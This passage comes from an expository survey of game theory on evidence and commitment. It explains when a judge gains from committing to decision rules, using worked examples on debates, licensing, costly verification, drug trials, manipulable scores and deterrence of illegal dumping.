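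Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal debate rule has some pair of issues like this. They also asked students at Tel Aviv University how they would answer an opponent in similar debates. In one question, the opponent had quoted an expert report that one television channel was better on Tuesdays, and the students could reply with a report favouring the other channel on either Wednesdays or Thursdays. Of 58 students, 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply, although the day made no difference to the quality of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people take a reply about Thursday as an admission that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

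These small surveys show only that people treat some replies as stronger than others. Real debates are unlikely to use the exact rule in the table, which is hard to state without listing the issues by number. In another question, the issues were cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere. A judge could easily announce that the defendant must answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, but he would then make seven mistakes.

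### Why two verdicts limit what commitment can add

A judge who can only rule for one side or the other cannot threaten to punish both advocates, and that threat could have made commitment valuable.

Suppose the plaintiff and the defendant both know whether damages are due, each possibility is equally likely, and neither can prove anything. If the plaintiff says damages are due and the defendant says they aren't, the judge can't tell who is lying. The judge can't punish both, because ruling against either one rewards the other. Both advocates can make the same statements whatever the truth, so the judge is right half the time, with or without commitment.

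Now suppose the judge can also fine both sides so heavily that each would rather lose the case. He commits to fining them whenever their accounts differ, and otherwise to ruling as they both say. If one side tells the truth, the other does best to tell it too, so there is an equilibrium in which the judge is always right. But if he dislikes imposing the fines, he will not impose them without commitment. When the accounts differed, he would instead pick one of the two verdicts, and the side that expected to benefit would have a reason to lie.

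The fines don't guarantee honesty, because both sides telling the same lie is also an equilibrium. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, design rules that combine fines with evidence to eliminate such equilibria. In their model, the advocates know the truth but not what evidence their opponents hold. Under certain conditions on the evidence, every equilibrium leads to the right decision, and nobody pays a fine. Banerjee and Chen assume that the designer can commit, and don't compare this with what he could achieve without commitment.

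There is a more general argument that commitment has no value when there are only two verdicts and no fines, and both advocates know everything relevant, including what the other can prove. It adapts a proof for a single advocate in Lipman's lectures, but the extension to two opponents is a sketch, not a refereed theorem.

For any rule and any set of facts, the advocates are playing a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever improves one side's chance of winning reduces the other's equally. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, the plaintiff's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium between the advocates. The judge's payoff from a rule he has committed to therefore doesn't depend on how they choose among equally good plans. The argument then has three steps:

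1. Start with the best rule the judge could commit to, and find all the plans that are optimal for each advocate under it. Suppose the advocates must choose from these plans, while the judge may respond however he likes. This restricted game has an equilibrium.
2. Suppose the judge's response in that equilibrium does better against the advocates' plans than the best rule does. He could then commit to following the best rule almost always and using the new response with a tiny probability. In a zero-sum game, the first effect of such a small change depends only on plans that were already optimal. The advocates are already choosing among these as well as they can against the new response, so the mixture would do better than the best rule, which is impossible.
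3. The best rule must therefore be a best response to the plans the advocates chose in the restricted game. Those plans are also optimal under the best rule, so together they form an equilibrium without commitment.

This argument doesn't ensure that the judge responds sensibly to evidence he never expected to see, so the five-issue debate needed the separate check above. It doesn't extend to advocates who know different things, either. In the earlier example of Ann and Bob with correlated values, the judge also couldn't punish both, but he gained a little from committing to a lottery.

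## Which preferences make commitment strictly valuable?

The threat to fine both sides of a lawsuit depended on a punishment that both sides disliked and that the judge would rather not impose. A judge who faces only one advocate can also gain from commitment, given the right preferences. The supplement by Ben-Porath and colleagues contains three examples, each with one advocate who can be either of two types. The judge gains by screening the types according to their tastes in one, by making a threat in another, and by paying a bribe in the third.

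### Screening by what each type would trade

A university is deciding whether to buy a researcher an instrument that costs 3 (the story is added here, but the numbers are from the supplement). The instrument is worth either 5 or 1 to the researcher, with equal probability. Only he knows which, and he has no evidence. The university can also give him cash. If it buys the instrument, it gains the instrument's value to him minus the cost. Any cash it pays him is subtracted from its payoff.

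If the university asks what the instrument is worth and buys it for anyone who says 5, every researcher will say 5. Suppose it instead commits to offering a choice between the instrument and 1 in cash. A researcher who values the instrument at 5 takes it. One who values it at 1 is indifferent and, by the usual convention on ties, takes the cash. The university's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(5-3) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0.5.$$

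It is worth paying the second researcher because buying him the instrument would lose 2.

Without commitment, the university would never pay the cash, because once a researcher has admitted that the instrument is worth only 1 to him, the university can just not buy it. Researchers foresee this, so they all ask for the instrument, and the university learns nothing. The average value equals the cost, so the university's payoff is 0 whether it buys or not.

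Simple type dependence fails here because one type is indifferent between the instrument and 1 in cash, while the other strongly prefers the instrument. The university can therefore separate the types without any evidence.

Commitment can also help a judge who takes advice, because different types of expert may want different decisions. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) models an expert who gives unverifiable advice and a judge who, if he can commit, does so by capping the decision. Commitment helps exactly when the conflict between them is strictly between 0 and 1/2 on the paper's scale. With no conflict, the advice is already reliable, and with too much, the judge learns nothing useful from the expert even with a cap. The judge can also run a public study before hearing the advice. In the paper's main example, a judge who can't commit runs one because it makes the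 advice more informative. A judge who can commit doesn't need the study because the cap already has this effect.

### Threatening something that every type dislikes

In the example with a threat, retold here with jobs, a manager has to assign a new employee to accounts, assign him to sales, or dismiss him. The employee has trained for one of the two jobs and has a certificate to prove it, which he may show or withhold. He wants to do the other job so that he can learn it, but the manager wants him to do the one he knows.

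| Decision | Employee's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The job he trained for | 0 | 1 |
| The other job | 1 | 0 |
| Dismissal | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the manager commits to dismissing anyone who doesn't show a certificate. Every employee then shows his certificate and gets the job he trained for, so the manager never has to dismiss anyone and his payoff is 1, the highest possible.

A manager who hasn't committed would never dismiss an employee, since he prefers giving him either job. An employee who shows his certificate gets 0, so he loses nothing by hiding it. The manager does no better than if he guessed what the employee had trained for. The manager's expected payoff is the prior probability of the more likely type, which is 0.5 if the types are equally likely and 0.7 if 70% of employees trained in accounts.

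Every employee here can prove his type, but the manager can't get him to do so by assuming the worst about silence, the way Milgrom's buyer did. If the manager assumes a silent employee trained in accounts, he sends him to accounts, which is where an employee trained in sales wants to go.

If the manager couldn't dismiss anyone, the two types would have exactly opposite preferences, so simple type dependence would hold and commitment would be worth nothing. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain why in their main paper. Suppose two types with opposite preferences each accept the outcome a committed rule gives them, and the judge threatens a third outcome to deter departures from the rule. The threatened outcome must lie between the other two on their common scale, or one of the types would prefer it to his own. The judge can then replace the threat with the outcome meant for one of the types.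 Neither type gains by departing from the rule to get it, and the judge is willing to choose it if he believes he is facing that type. This argument doesn't cover dismissal, which doesn't lie between the two jobs because both types rank it last.

Being able to threaten refusal can also be valuable when the judge sometimes has to carry out the threat. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), only the advocate knows which projects are available, and the judge chooses among those the advocate proposes. A judge who hasn't committed picks the proposed project he likes best, so the advocate proposes only his own favourite and gets it.

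For example, suppose project A is always available and project B is available half the time. The advocate gets 10 from A and 5 from B, while the judge gets 1 from A and 6 from B. Without commitment, the advocate always proposes A, and the judge gets 1. If the judge commits to refusing A, he gets B whenever it is available, for an average of 3. If he instead commits to accepting A half the time, he averages 3.25, because the advocate is still willing to propose B when it is available, and the judge sometimes gets A when it isn't. The theorems on single advocates don't cover this case, since what the advocate shows determines which decisions the judge can make.

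### Paying for unfavourable evidence

In the example with a bribe, a judge decides whether to give an applicant a licence, which is worth 1 to the applicant. Half of applicants deserve it but can't prove anything. The other half don't deserve it and can prove that they don't, for example with a failed inspection report. The judge gets 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. He can also pay applicants cash, which costs him λ per unit.

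The best committed rule pays 1 to anyone who shows a failed report and gives a licence to everyone else. Undeserving applicants are then willing to show their reports, and the judge always makes the right decision. His expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(1-\lambda) + \tfrac12 = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

A judge who hasn't committed will not pay for a report he has already seen, so undeserving applicants hide their reports. The judge can't tell applicants apart, and his expected payoff is 0.

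The dean gained nothing by bribing a professor who had a rejection letter, because the dean could offer only salary. The licensing judge can offer cash as well as a licence. Giving a licence to an undeserving applicant lowers the judge's payoff by 2 and benefits the applicant by 1, while giving the applicant the same benefit in cash lowers the judge's payoff by λ. The supplement assumes that λ is below 1, but the bribe is worth paying for any λ below 2.

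Since both types of applicant want the same things, this example satisfies simple type dependence. The theorem still doesn't apply, because Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that the judge puts a single weight on each type's utility, regardless of its source. The licensing judge minds an undeserving applicant getting a licence more than he minds paying that applicant an equivalent sum.

The university and the licensing judge need to commit only to the payment. The judge wants to refuse the licence anyway once an applicant has shown a failed report, and the university doesn't want to buy the instrument for a researcher who has chosen cash.

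*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) examines this kind of partial commitment in games without evidence. The parties can promise payments that depend on the judge's decision and on the facts, which later come to light. If the judge promises first, the parties can always achieve the highest possible total payoff. If the advocate promises first or both promise at once, they may not be able to. In one game with two decisions, the total under either of these last two arrangements is never higher than it would be if the judge ignored the advocate.

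### When the judge doesn't care how the advocate breaks ties

Under the university's rule, a researcher who values the instrument at 1 is indifferent between the cash and the instrument, but the university loses 1 if he takes the cash and 2 if he takes the instrument. The licensing judge is in a similar position, because an undeserving applicant is equally happy with a bribe or a licence.

In *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, a 2019 working paper revised in 2023, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman show that the gain comes from how the advocate breaks ties between best responses. They call a game aligned if, under some best committed rule, the judge gets the same payoff from every best response of the advocate. In an aligned game with one advocate and finitely many plans on each side, some equilibrium without commitment gives the judge as much as his best committed rule.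 The proof follows the same steps as the earlier argument about two opponents and two verdicts, where the judge's payoff from a rule also didn't depend on how ties were broken.

The condition covers most of the earlier results for a single advocate:

- When the judge can only accept or reject, all of an advocate's best responses give him the same chance of acceptance, and nothing else about his response matters to the judge.
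- In the models of Hart and colleagues and of Sher, all best responses to a best rule without randomisation give the advocate the same utility, and the judge's payoff depends only on that utility and the type.
- In Ben-Porath and colleagues' 2019 model, the averaging step ensures that types with the same payoff get the same decision.

Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021), in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, reach a similar conclusion in a model without evidence. Their central assumption is that the judge's payoff depends only on the advocate's payoff and type. The university example violates this, because the instrument and 1 in cash are worth the same to one type of researcher but cost the university different amounts. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this assumption isn't enough by itself in Vohra and colleagues' model, because the advocate also takes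 an action the judge can't see. Vohra and colleagues therefore add another assumption, similar to the property that the averaging step gives.

The manager's game is aligned, although commitment could raise his payoff from 0.5 to 1. Under his rule, every employee strictly prefers to show a certificate, so there are no ties to break. The theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on a threat the judge wouldn't carry out. In one such equilibrium, the manager plans to dismiss silent employees, and everyone shows a certificate.

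To guarantee an equilibrium without empty threats, Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that the judge's payoff is a linear function of the advocate's:

$$v(t,x) = \nu(t)\,u(t,x) + \psi(t).$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $t$ is the type, $u$ is the advocate's payoff and $v$ is the judge's. (Their formal statement refers only to alignment, but the manager's game shows that alignment isn't enough.) With only two decisions, the judge's payoff can always take this form.

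Under this assumption, their result also holds when an advocate can't predict how his evidence will turn out, as when he names a referee without knowing exactly what the referee will say. Squared error doesn't satisfy the assumption. Suppose a worker can choose among tests whose scores equal his true value on average, some riskier than others. An employer who minimises squared error can commit to paying a wage equal to the score. Every test then gives the worker the same average wage, so he is willing to take one that reveals his value exactly. But the employer is not indifferent between the tests, because he would overpay or underpay a worker who took a risky one. Without commitment, the employer would pay according to what he inferred from the score, and a worker of low value would take a risky test in the hope of a score that made him look better. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this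 employer does strictly better with commitment than in any equilibrium without it.

### Cliffs in the judge's payoff

If the university offered 0.99 in cash instead of 1, every researcher would take the instrument, and the university's expected payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0. In the earlier grants example, the foundation offered silent applicants a 50% chance of a large grant. If it had made that chance slightly better, applicants with proof would have hidden their proof, and the foundation's payoff would also have dropped sharply, from 0.8 to about −0.1.

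Hancart proves that in games with a single advocate, commitment is valuable only if the judge's payoff has a discontinuity like this at the best rule. Let $V$ be the judge's payoff from committing to a rule, assuming that the advocate breaks ties in the judge's favour. If the advocate has finitely many plans, not counting randomisations among them, and $V$ is continuous at the best rule, then some equilibrium without commitment gives the judge the same payoff as committing to that rule.

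Every aligned game meets this condition. When the judge changes his rule slightly, any response that is best for the advocate afterward was already best before. In an aligned game, all the responses that were best before the change gave the judge the same payoff, so his payoff can't jump.

A game can also meet Hancart's condition without being aligned. In an example from the paper, a judge decides how much to invest in one of two products, and the advocate secretly decides whether to improve his own skills. The advocate is indifferent about improving them as long as the investment goes to the product he prefers, but he won't do it if the investment goes to the other. The judge cares about the advocate's skills, so the game isn't aligned. But the effect of these skills on the judge's payoff is proportional to the size of the investment. As the judge reduces his investment in the advocate's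 preferred product to zero, the skills matter less and less. By the time the advocate refuses to improve them, the judge loses nothing from the refusal, so his payoff doesn't drop suddenly.

In the proof, we look for an equilibrium near the best rule, $R^*$. Let $V^*$ be the judge's payoff from committing to $R^*$.

1. If $V$ is continuous at $R^*$, then every rule close enough to $R^*$ has a best response that would also give the judge $V^*$ under $R^*$ itself. Suppose instead that there were rules ever closer to $R^*$ without such a response. Since the advocate has finitely many plans, one of them would keep recurring as the judge's preferred best response to these rules. That plan is worth less than $V^*$ under $R^*$, so the judge's payoff would jump as he reached $R^*$.
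2. Now restrict the judge to rules close to $R^*$, and restrict the advocate to the best responses just described. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees a rule and a plan that are each a best choice given the other.
3. The judge could have chosen $R^*$, which would give him $V^*$ against this plan, so the rule he did choose gives him at least $V^*$. It can't give him more, because the plan is a best response to that rule and no committed rule yields more than $V^*$.
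4. A rule far from $R^*$ can't do better against this plan either. If one did, the judge could follow $R^*$ almost always and the distant rule occasionally. This mixture would be close to $R^*$ and would also do better than $V^*$, contradicting the choice of rule in step 2.

The judge is therefore willing to follow the rule from step 2 without commitment, and it gives him $V^*$. Like the result for aligned games, this guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. The manager's payoff doesn't drop abruptly, since a slightly weaker threat of dismissal would work just as well. But his equilibrium still depends on a threat he wouldn't carry out.

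### A cliff when both types rank decisions the same way

In Hancart's example of a valuable commitment, a judge faces two types of advocate and chooses among three decisions, retold here as a small, a medium and a large budget. Suppose 40% of advocates are strong and can't prove anything, and the other 60% are weak and can prove that they are weak.

| Budget | Strong advocate's payoff | Weak advocate's payoff | Judge's payoff if strong | Judge's payoff if weak |
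|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.1 |
| Large | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

A judge who hasn't committed gives a small budget to anyone who proves that he is weak. Weak advocates will therefore hide their proof unless silence also earns a small budget for certain. In either case every advocate gets the same treatment, and the judge does best with medium budgets:

$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times (-0.1) = 1.54.$$

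Giving everyone a small budget or everyone a large one would yield 1.40.

Suppose he instead commits to giving a medium budget to anyone who proves that he is weak. Anyone who stays silent gets a large budget with probability 0.7 and a small one with probability 0.3. A weak advocate gets 0.7 on average either way, so he is willing to show his proof. The judge's expected payoff is

$$0.4\,(0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 5) + 0.6 \times (-0.1) = 1.58.$$

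No other rule does better. If the judge rewarded proof even slightly less than this, weak advocates would hide it and take the lottery. He would then get −0.4 from each of them instead of −0.1, and his expected payoff would drop from 1.58 to 1.40.

The judge can't follow this rule without commitment. If an advocate proved he was weak, the judge would want to give him a small budget, and if an advocate stayed silent, the judge would know he was strong and want to give him a large budget with certainty.

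The rule separates the types by their attitude to risk. Both types prefer larger budgets. A strong advocate gets 2.4 on average from the lottery and 2 from a medium budget, and so prefers the lottery, while a weak advocate is indifferent between the two. Under simple type dependence, the strong advocate would be indifferent too.

The judge would then have no reason to treat strong and weak advocates differently. His payoff is the advocate's utility times a weight (1 for a strong advocate, −3 for a weak one), plus an amount that depends only on the budget, which is 1 for a small budget and 2 for a medium or large one. This amount averages 1.7 for the lottery, 0.3 less than for a medium budget. If both types were indifferent between the lottery and a medium budget, the judge would prefer to give both a medium budget. In the example, he offers strong advocates the lottery because the extra 0.4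 of utility it gives them outweighs the 0.3 he loses.

### Why the theorem doesn't extend directly to several advocates

Hancart's proof requires that any mixture of two possible responses to a rule is also a possible response. A single advocate's best responses meet this requirement, because any mixture of two optimal plans is also optimal. But when there are several advocates, the possible responses are the Nash equilibria of the game between them, and a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

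A mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. But if each driver independently keeps left a quarter of the time, either would do better by always keeping right. Hancart notes that this problem disappears if the advocates can coordinate through private recommendations from a mediator, because such arrangements can always be mixed. The judge then doesn't need to commit if every rule near the best one allows a response that would be worth $V^*$ under the best rule. Hancart derives this property from continuity, but only for a single advocate.

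Having several advocates can also make commitment valuable when evidence is random. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that a judge allocating one good may then gain from commitment, even if his payoff is just the value of whoever receives the good. Their 2019 theorem showed that the same judge gains nothing from commitment when each advocate knows exactly what his evidence will prove.

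## Does commitment pay when evidence is costly to check, gather or forge?

In most of the games discussed so far, the advocate already has his evidence and can show it without effort or expense, and the judge can trust it. Real judges often have to spend time or money to find out whether a claim is true, and real advocates often have to produce their evidence, or can spend time or money to improve it. Judges gain from commitment more often in these settings.

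### Why an unbound judge stops checking

Suppose half of the people who could claim an award deserve it. Nobody has any evidence, but the judge can pay 1 to check a claim and learn the truth. Granting the award is worth 4 to him if the claimant deserves it and −6 if not. A claimant who fails the check is refused and suffers no other penalty.

A judge who binds himself to checking every claim leaves the undeserving with nothing to gain by claiming. By the usual convention on ties they stay away, and his expected payoff is

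$$\tfrac12(4-1) = 1.5.$$

The judge can't gain by checking slightly less. If he granted 1% of claims unchecked, every undeserving person would have a small chance of an award and nothing to lose, so they would all claim, and his payoff would drop to 0.98. Under Hancart's theorem, commitment is valuable only if there is this kind of abrupt drop.

An unbound judge can't keep up the checks. If only deserving people claim, every check confirms what he already knows, and he would rather grant the award at once and get 4 instead of 3. The undeserving foresee this and claim too. Checking is worth its cost only if enough claims are false. A check costs 1 and saves 6 when it exposes a liar, so at least one claim in six must be false. If a share $s$ of the undeserving claim, this means

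$$\frac{s}{1+s} \ge \frac16, \quad\text{or}\quad s \ge \frac15.$$

In the best equilibrium without commitment, a fifth of the undeserving people make a claim and the judge checks every claimant. He always decides correctly, but he also checks the liars, who are a tenth of the population. Those extra checks reduce his payoff to 1.4, so the value of commitment is 0.1. This problem doesn't arise in Glazer and Rubinstein's questioning game. The judge there can check only part of a claim, but the check is free, so he gains nothing by skipping it.

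Penalties for lying make commitment more valuable. Suppose a liar who fails the check also pays a fine equal to what the award is worth to him, and the judge doesn't benefit from the fine. The bound judge then needs to check only half of all claims, chosen at random, because a liar is as likely to lose the value of the award as to gain it, and so gains nothing on average. The judge's payoff rises to 1.75.

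The judge who doesn't commit still gets only 1.4. The fine doesn't change his incentive to check, so a fifth of the undeserving must still lie for checking to be worthwhile. He now checks half as many claims, which saves him 0.3, but he loses the same amount on awards to liars he didn't check.

### Checking rival claims

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) find the best committed rule for a judge who has one good to allocate among several advocates and can check any of them at a cost. Their work extends a literature that Robert Townsend began in 1979 with models of a single advocate and monetary payments.

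The best rule again favours one advocate. Suppose the dean has one post to give to economics or history, the post's value in each department is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. Say the dean favours economics. If history reports less than 40, economics gets the post without a check. Otherwise the dean checks whichever department reports the higher value, and gives that department the post if its report is true.

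At the cutoff of 40, the benefit of a check equals its cost of 8. If history is worth $t$, giving the post to the better department instead of always to economics raises the post's expected value from 50 to $50 + t^2/200$, a gain of 8 when $t$ is 40. Under this rule the dean averages 60.8 after paying for checks. He would average 50 if he never checked, and 58.7 if he always checked the department with the higher report.

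Both departments report honestly under this rule, so the dean's checks never expose a lie. If history reports 70 and economics 50, he would rather give history the post without checking and save the 8. But if the departments expected him to do that, both would report 100.

Ben-Porath and colleagues note that, under this rule, even a dean who can commit is more likely to favour a department that is costly to check, which gives departments a reason to make themselves hard to check.

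Ben-Porath and colleagues (2019) show how to find such rules by converting the problem into one with Dye evidence. In the converted version of the award problem, deserving claimants have proof of their type, and the value of granting them the award falls from 4 to 3 to allow for the check. Undeserving claimants have no proof, and the value of granting them the award rises from −6 to −5, because giving them some chance of an award would make lying less tempting and reduce the need for checks. The judge in the converted game grants the award only to those with proof. His payoff is 1.5, the same as in the original problem with commitment.

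He would also get 1.5 in the converted game without commitment, but the paper warns that this property need not carry over to costly verification. It fails in this example because the value of a proven claim in the converted game already accounts for the cost of the check, whereas in the original problem the judge decides whether to check after he has heard the claim, and by then he prefers not to.

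### When the advocate has to produce the evidence

Some advocates must produce evidence without knowing how it will turn out, like the worker who could choose among safe and risky tests whose scores equal his value on average. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare two versions of this example in their working paper on acquiring evidence. In one version the employer can only decide whether to hire, and in the other he sets the wage.

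Suppose candidates are equally likely to be strong, with a productivity of 60, or weak, with a productivity of 30. A weak candidate can take a safe test, on which he scores 30, or a risky one, on which he is equally likely to score 60 or 0. The employer decides only whether to hire at a fixed wage of 40, so he gains 20 from hiring a strong candidate and loses 10 from hiring a weak one.

Without commitment, strong candidates take the safe test and weak ones gamble. A candidate who scores 60 is strong with probability 2/3 and worth 50 on average, so the employer hires him. The employer's expected payoff is

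$$\tfrac12 \times 20 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 10 = 7.5.$$

Commitment can't improve on this. Under any rule, a weak candidate can produce the same scores as a strong one half the time and a 0 otherwise, so he gets the job at least half as often as the strong candidate does. The employer wants to hire every strong candidate and as few weak ones as possible. Without commitment, he already hires every strong candidate and only half of the weak ones.

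Commitment does help the employer who sets the wage and minimises his squared error. With these numbers, he can promise to pay 60 for a score of 60, 30 for a score of 30 and nothing for any other score. Weak candidates are then willing to take the safe test, and his error is 0.

This works only because the employer has promised to pay nothing for a score of 0, although he knows that every candidate is worth at least 30. Without that promise he would pay 30 for a score of 0, and the gamble would be attractive because the candidate would get at least 30 either way. In the equilibrium the paper works out, weak candidates gamble, the employer pays 50 for a score of 60 and 30 for any other score, and the average squared error is 150.

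Squared error would not cause this problem if a candidate could predict his test results, because two plans that were equally good for him would then lead to the same wage under any rule without lotteries. When results are random, two such plans can have the same average wage but different spreads, so the no-gain result needs the stronger assumption of a linear payoff. If the employer can only hire or not hire, this assumption adds no restriction, because the candidate's chance of getting the job fully describes his gamble.

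Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the result for two decisions covers not only job tests but also an earlier finding by Deb, Pai and Said about a forecaster who privately knows how good her information is. The judge sees her successive predictions and what happened, and he doesn't need to commit to a way of assessing her record.

A judge who commits may also have to specify more when evidence is random. In the most general procedure, the advocate reports his type, the judge tells him which test to take, the advocate reports what it produced, and the judge tells him which of the results to show. The second exchange is unnecessary if the advocate can always show everything he has found, but it may still be needed when his evidence only proves his type. Suppose one type of advocate finds document A, document B or both, while the other type always finds only B. Document A proves the advocate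 is the first type but not whether he also found B, and for some preferences the judge does better by asking for B.

### Promising a standard of proof

Most research on gathering evidence assumes that the advocate starts out knowing no more than the judge. Ben-Porath and colleagues cite Henry and Ottaviani's 2019 work on research and approval as an example in which the judge also sees the results directly. When the advocate starts out uninformed, the judge can change how much evidence the advocate collects by promising a standard of proof, and commitment can be valuable even when the judge has only two decisions to choose from.

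In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, the judge would gain from being able to commit. Without commitment, the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that only just meets this standard, and the judge is right 70% of the time. If the judge instead commits to convicting only when the investigation makes guilt certain, the prosecutor can get only guilty defendants convicted. His best choice is then a perfectly informative investigation, so the judge is always right.

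The judge wouldn't stick to this standard without commitment, because he would rather convict if the prosecutor brought him a case with a 60% probability of guilt. But he wouldn't need commitment if the prosecutor knew from the start whether the defendant was guilty. The judge could then treat the choice of a vague investigation as a sign of innocence and acquit, whereas an uninformed prosecutor's choice isn't evidence of guilt or innocence.

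A judge may also need to promise a lower standard than he would later like to apply. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows which. The firm can run up to two trials at a cost of 4 each. An effective drug always passes a trial, and an ineffective drug passes half the time. Approval is worth 10 to the firm. The regulator gains 1 from approving an effective drug and loses 1.5 from approving an ineffective one.

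If the drug passes one trial, the regulator prefers to wait for a second, since the firm pays for it. The firm would go ahead, because it has already spent the first 4 and now has a 5/6 chance of approval. But a firm that foresees both trials expects to spend 7 for an expected gain of 6.25, so it never runs the first one. The regulator then rejects the drug and gets 0. If he commits to approving after one pass, the firm expects to gain 7.5 for a cost of 4 and runs the trial. The regulator's expected payoff is

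$$\tfrac12 \times 1 - \tfrac14 \times 1.5 = 0.125.$$

### When the advocate can inflate the evidence

Evidence games rule out forgery, but much of the data that judges use can be manipulated. Website owners tune their pages for search engines, sellers pay for fake reviews and students practise for the test. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a judge who uses such data should commit to giving it less weight than he will later want to.

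In their model, an advocate has a quality $\eta$, which the judge wants to match, and a gaming ability $\gamma$. The judge sees a score $x$ and makes an award that depends on it with weight $\beta$:

$$Y = \beta x + \beta_0, \qquad x = \eta + m\beta\gamma.$$

The more weight the judge gives the score, the more the advocate gains by inflating it. The parameter $m$ measures how easy inflation is for everyone. The judge minimises the average squared difference between the award and the quality, and doesn't consider what the advocate gives up to inflate the score.

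If all advocates had the same gaming ability, the judge could subtract the same amount from every score and recover each advocate's quality exactly, so commitment would add nothing. But some advocates inflate their scores more than others, so a high score may come from high quality or a talent for gaming.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, $m$ is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The judge can use $\beta_0$ to correct for average inflation. His remaining error comes from giving real differences in quality too little weight and from rewarding differences in gaming ability:

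$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

An unbound judge takes the advocates' behaviour as given and uses the weight that best predicts quality from the scores. This weight is the coefficient from a regression of quality on score, which is $1/(1+\beta^2)$ when advocates expect the weight $\beta$. In equilibrium, advocates expect the weight he chooses, so $\beta(1+\beta^2) = 1$ and the weight is about 0.68.

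The slope of the loss shows whether a bound judge should change this weight:

$$L'(\beta) = -2(1-\beta) + 4\beta^3.$$

At the equilibrium weight, $1-\beta$ equals $\beta^3$, so the slope is $2\beta^3$. This is positive, so a slightly lower weight reduces the loss. The best weight is about 0.59.

| Weight on the score | Loss from uninformative scores | Loss from misusing the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
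| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best with commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The equilibrium weight makes the best use of the scores the judge sees, so lowering it slightly would barely hurt him if advocates' behavior stayed the same. But advocates inflate less when the weight is lower, which makes the scores noticeably more informative. Once the judge has committed to 0.59 and the advocates have responded, the best weight to put on their scores is 0.74. If he switched to it, advocates would expect this and inflate more.

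Commitment reduces the loss by about 9% in this example, but the reduction can be much larger. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the equilibrium without commitment is barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect. This case requires gaming ability to be strongly negatively correlated with quality, as it might be if sellers who buy fake reviews also make worse products.

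The advice suits a judge whose rule determines how much advocates inflate, such as a dominant search engine. A small bank that gave credit scores too little weight would lose out to its competitors without changing how borrowers behave. In a competitive market, we should therefore expect judges to use the equilibrium weight, and only a regulator or a cartel could lower it.

The result also depends on the judge caring mainly about quality. A college might value the ability to prepare for a test, because it helps students in later courses. If the college values this ability enough, the result can reverse, since giving the score more weight can make it more informative about that ability. The model is also limited to linear rules.

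### Judging the case or deterring the conduct

A court's rule can change what people do before they come to court, as well as what they show the judge. Suppose firms can save 50 by dumping waste illegally, and the fine is 100. Inspectors find suspicious traces at 80% of firms that dump and 10% of those that don't. If the court always fines firms with traces, the expected fine is 80 for a firm that dumps and 10 for one that doesn't. Dumping adds 70 to a firm's expected fine and saves it only 50, so no firm dumps.

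But every firm with traces is then innocent, and a court that decides each case on the balance of probabilities would acquit them all. Firms that foresaw this would go back to dumping. For traces to make guilt at least as likely as innocence, the share $s$ of firms that dump must satisfy

$$0.8\,s \ge 0.1\,(1-s), \quad\text{or}\quad s \ge \tfrac19.$$

So without commitment, at least a ninth of firms dump in every equilibrium, for much the same reason that a fifth of undeserving people had to claim the award. In another equilibrium every firm dumps and the court fines them all, whether or not it finds traces, so its verdicts are all correct but deter nobody.

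Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a standard of proof meant to influence conduct should be set by weighing the harmful acts that a lower standard would deter against the harmless ones it would discourage. The likelihood that the defendant is guilty is not enough alone to set it. In the example, always fining firms with traces stops the dumping, but it costs each honest firm 10 on average, so honest firms that earn less than 10 will close. If there are many such firms, the court may do better to require stronger evidence, even though some firms will then dump.

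## Can a judge without commitment count on the good equilibrium?

The theorems showing that commitment has no value compare the best rule the judge could commit to with one particular equilibrium, usually the best one for the judge. Many evidence games have other equilibria, and the judge may end up in one of those. In the debate with five issues, the best equilibrium led to three mistakes, while one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural led to seven.

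### A dean who ignores acceptance letters

In the original game, the dean couldn't ignore all documents and pay everyone 60, because an acceptance letter proved that a professor was worth 90. Hart and colleagues show that he can do so in the variant with a fourth type, a professor with one acceptance and one rejection.

| Professor's letters | Probability | Value | Salary in the good equilibrium | Salary in the bad equilibrium |
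|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 20% | 102 | 90 | 60 |
| Both | 5% | 42 | 90 | 60 |
| None | 50% | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Rejection only | 25% | 30 | 50 | 60 |

In the bad equilibrium, no professor shows anything and the dean pays everyone the average value. Suppose a professor surprises him with an acceptance. The dean can't tell whether this professor is also hiding a rejection. If he thinks that the probability of this is $p$, he values the professor at

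$$102\,(1-p) + 42\,p = 102 - 60p,$$

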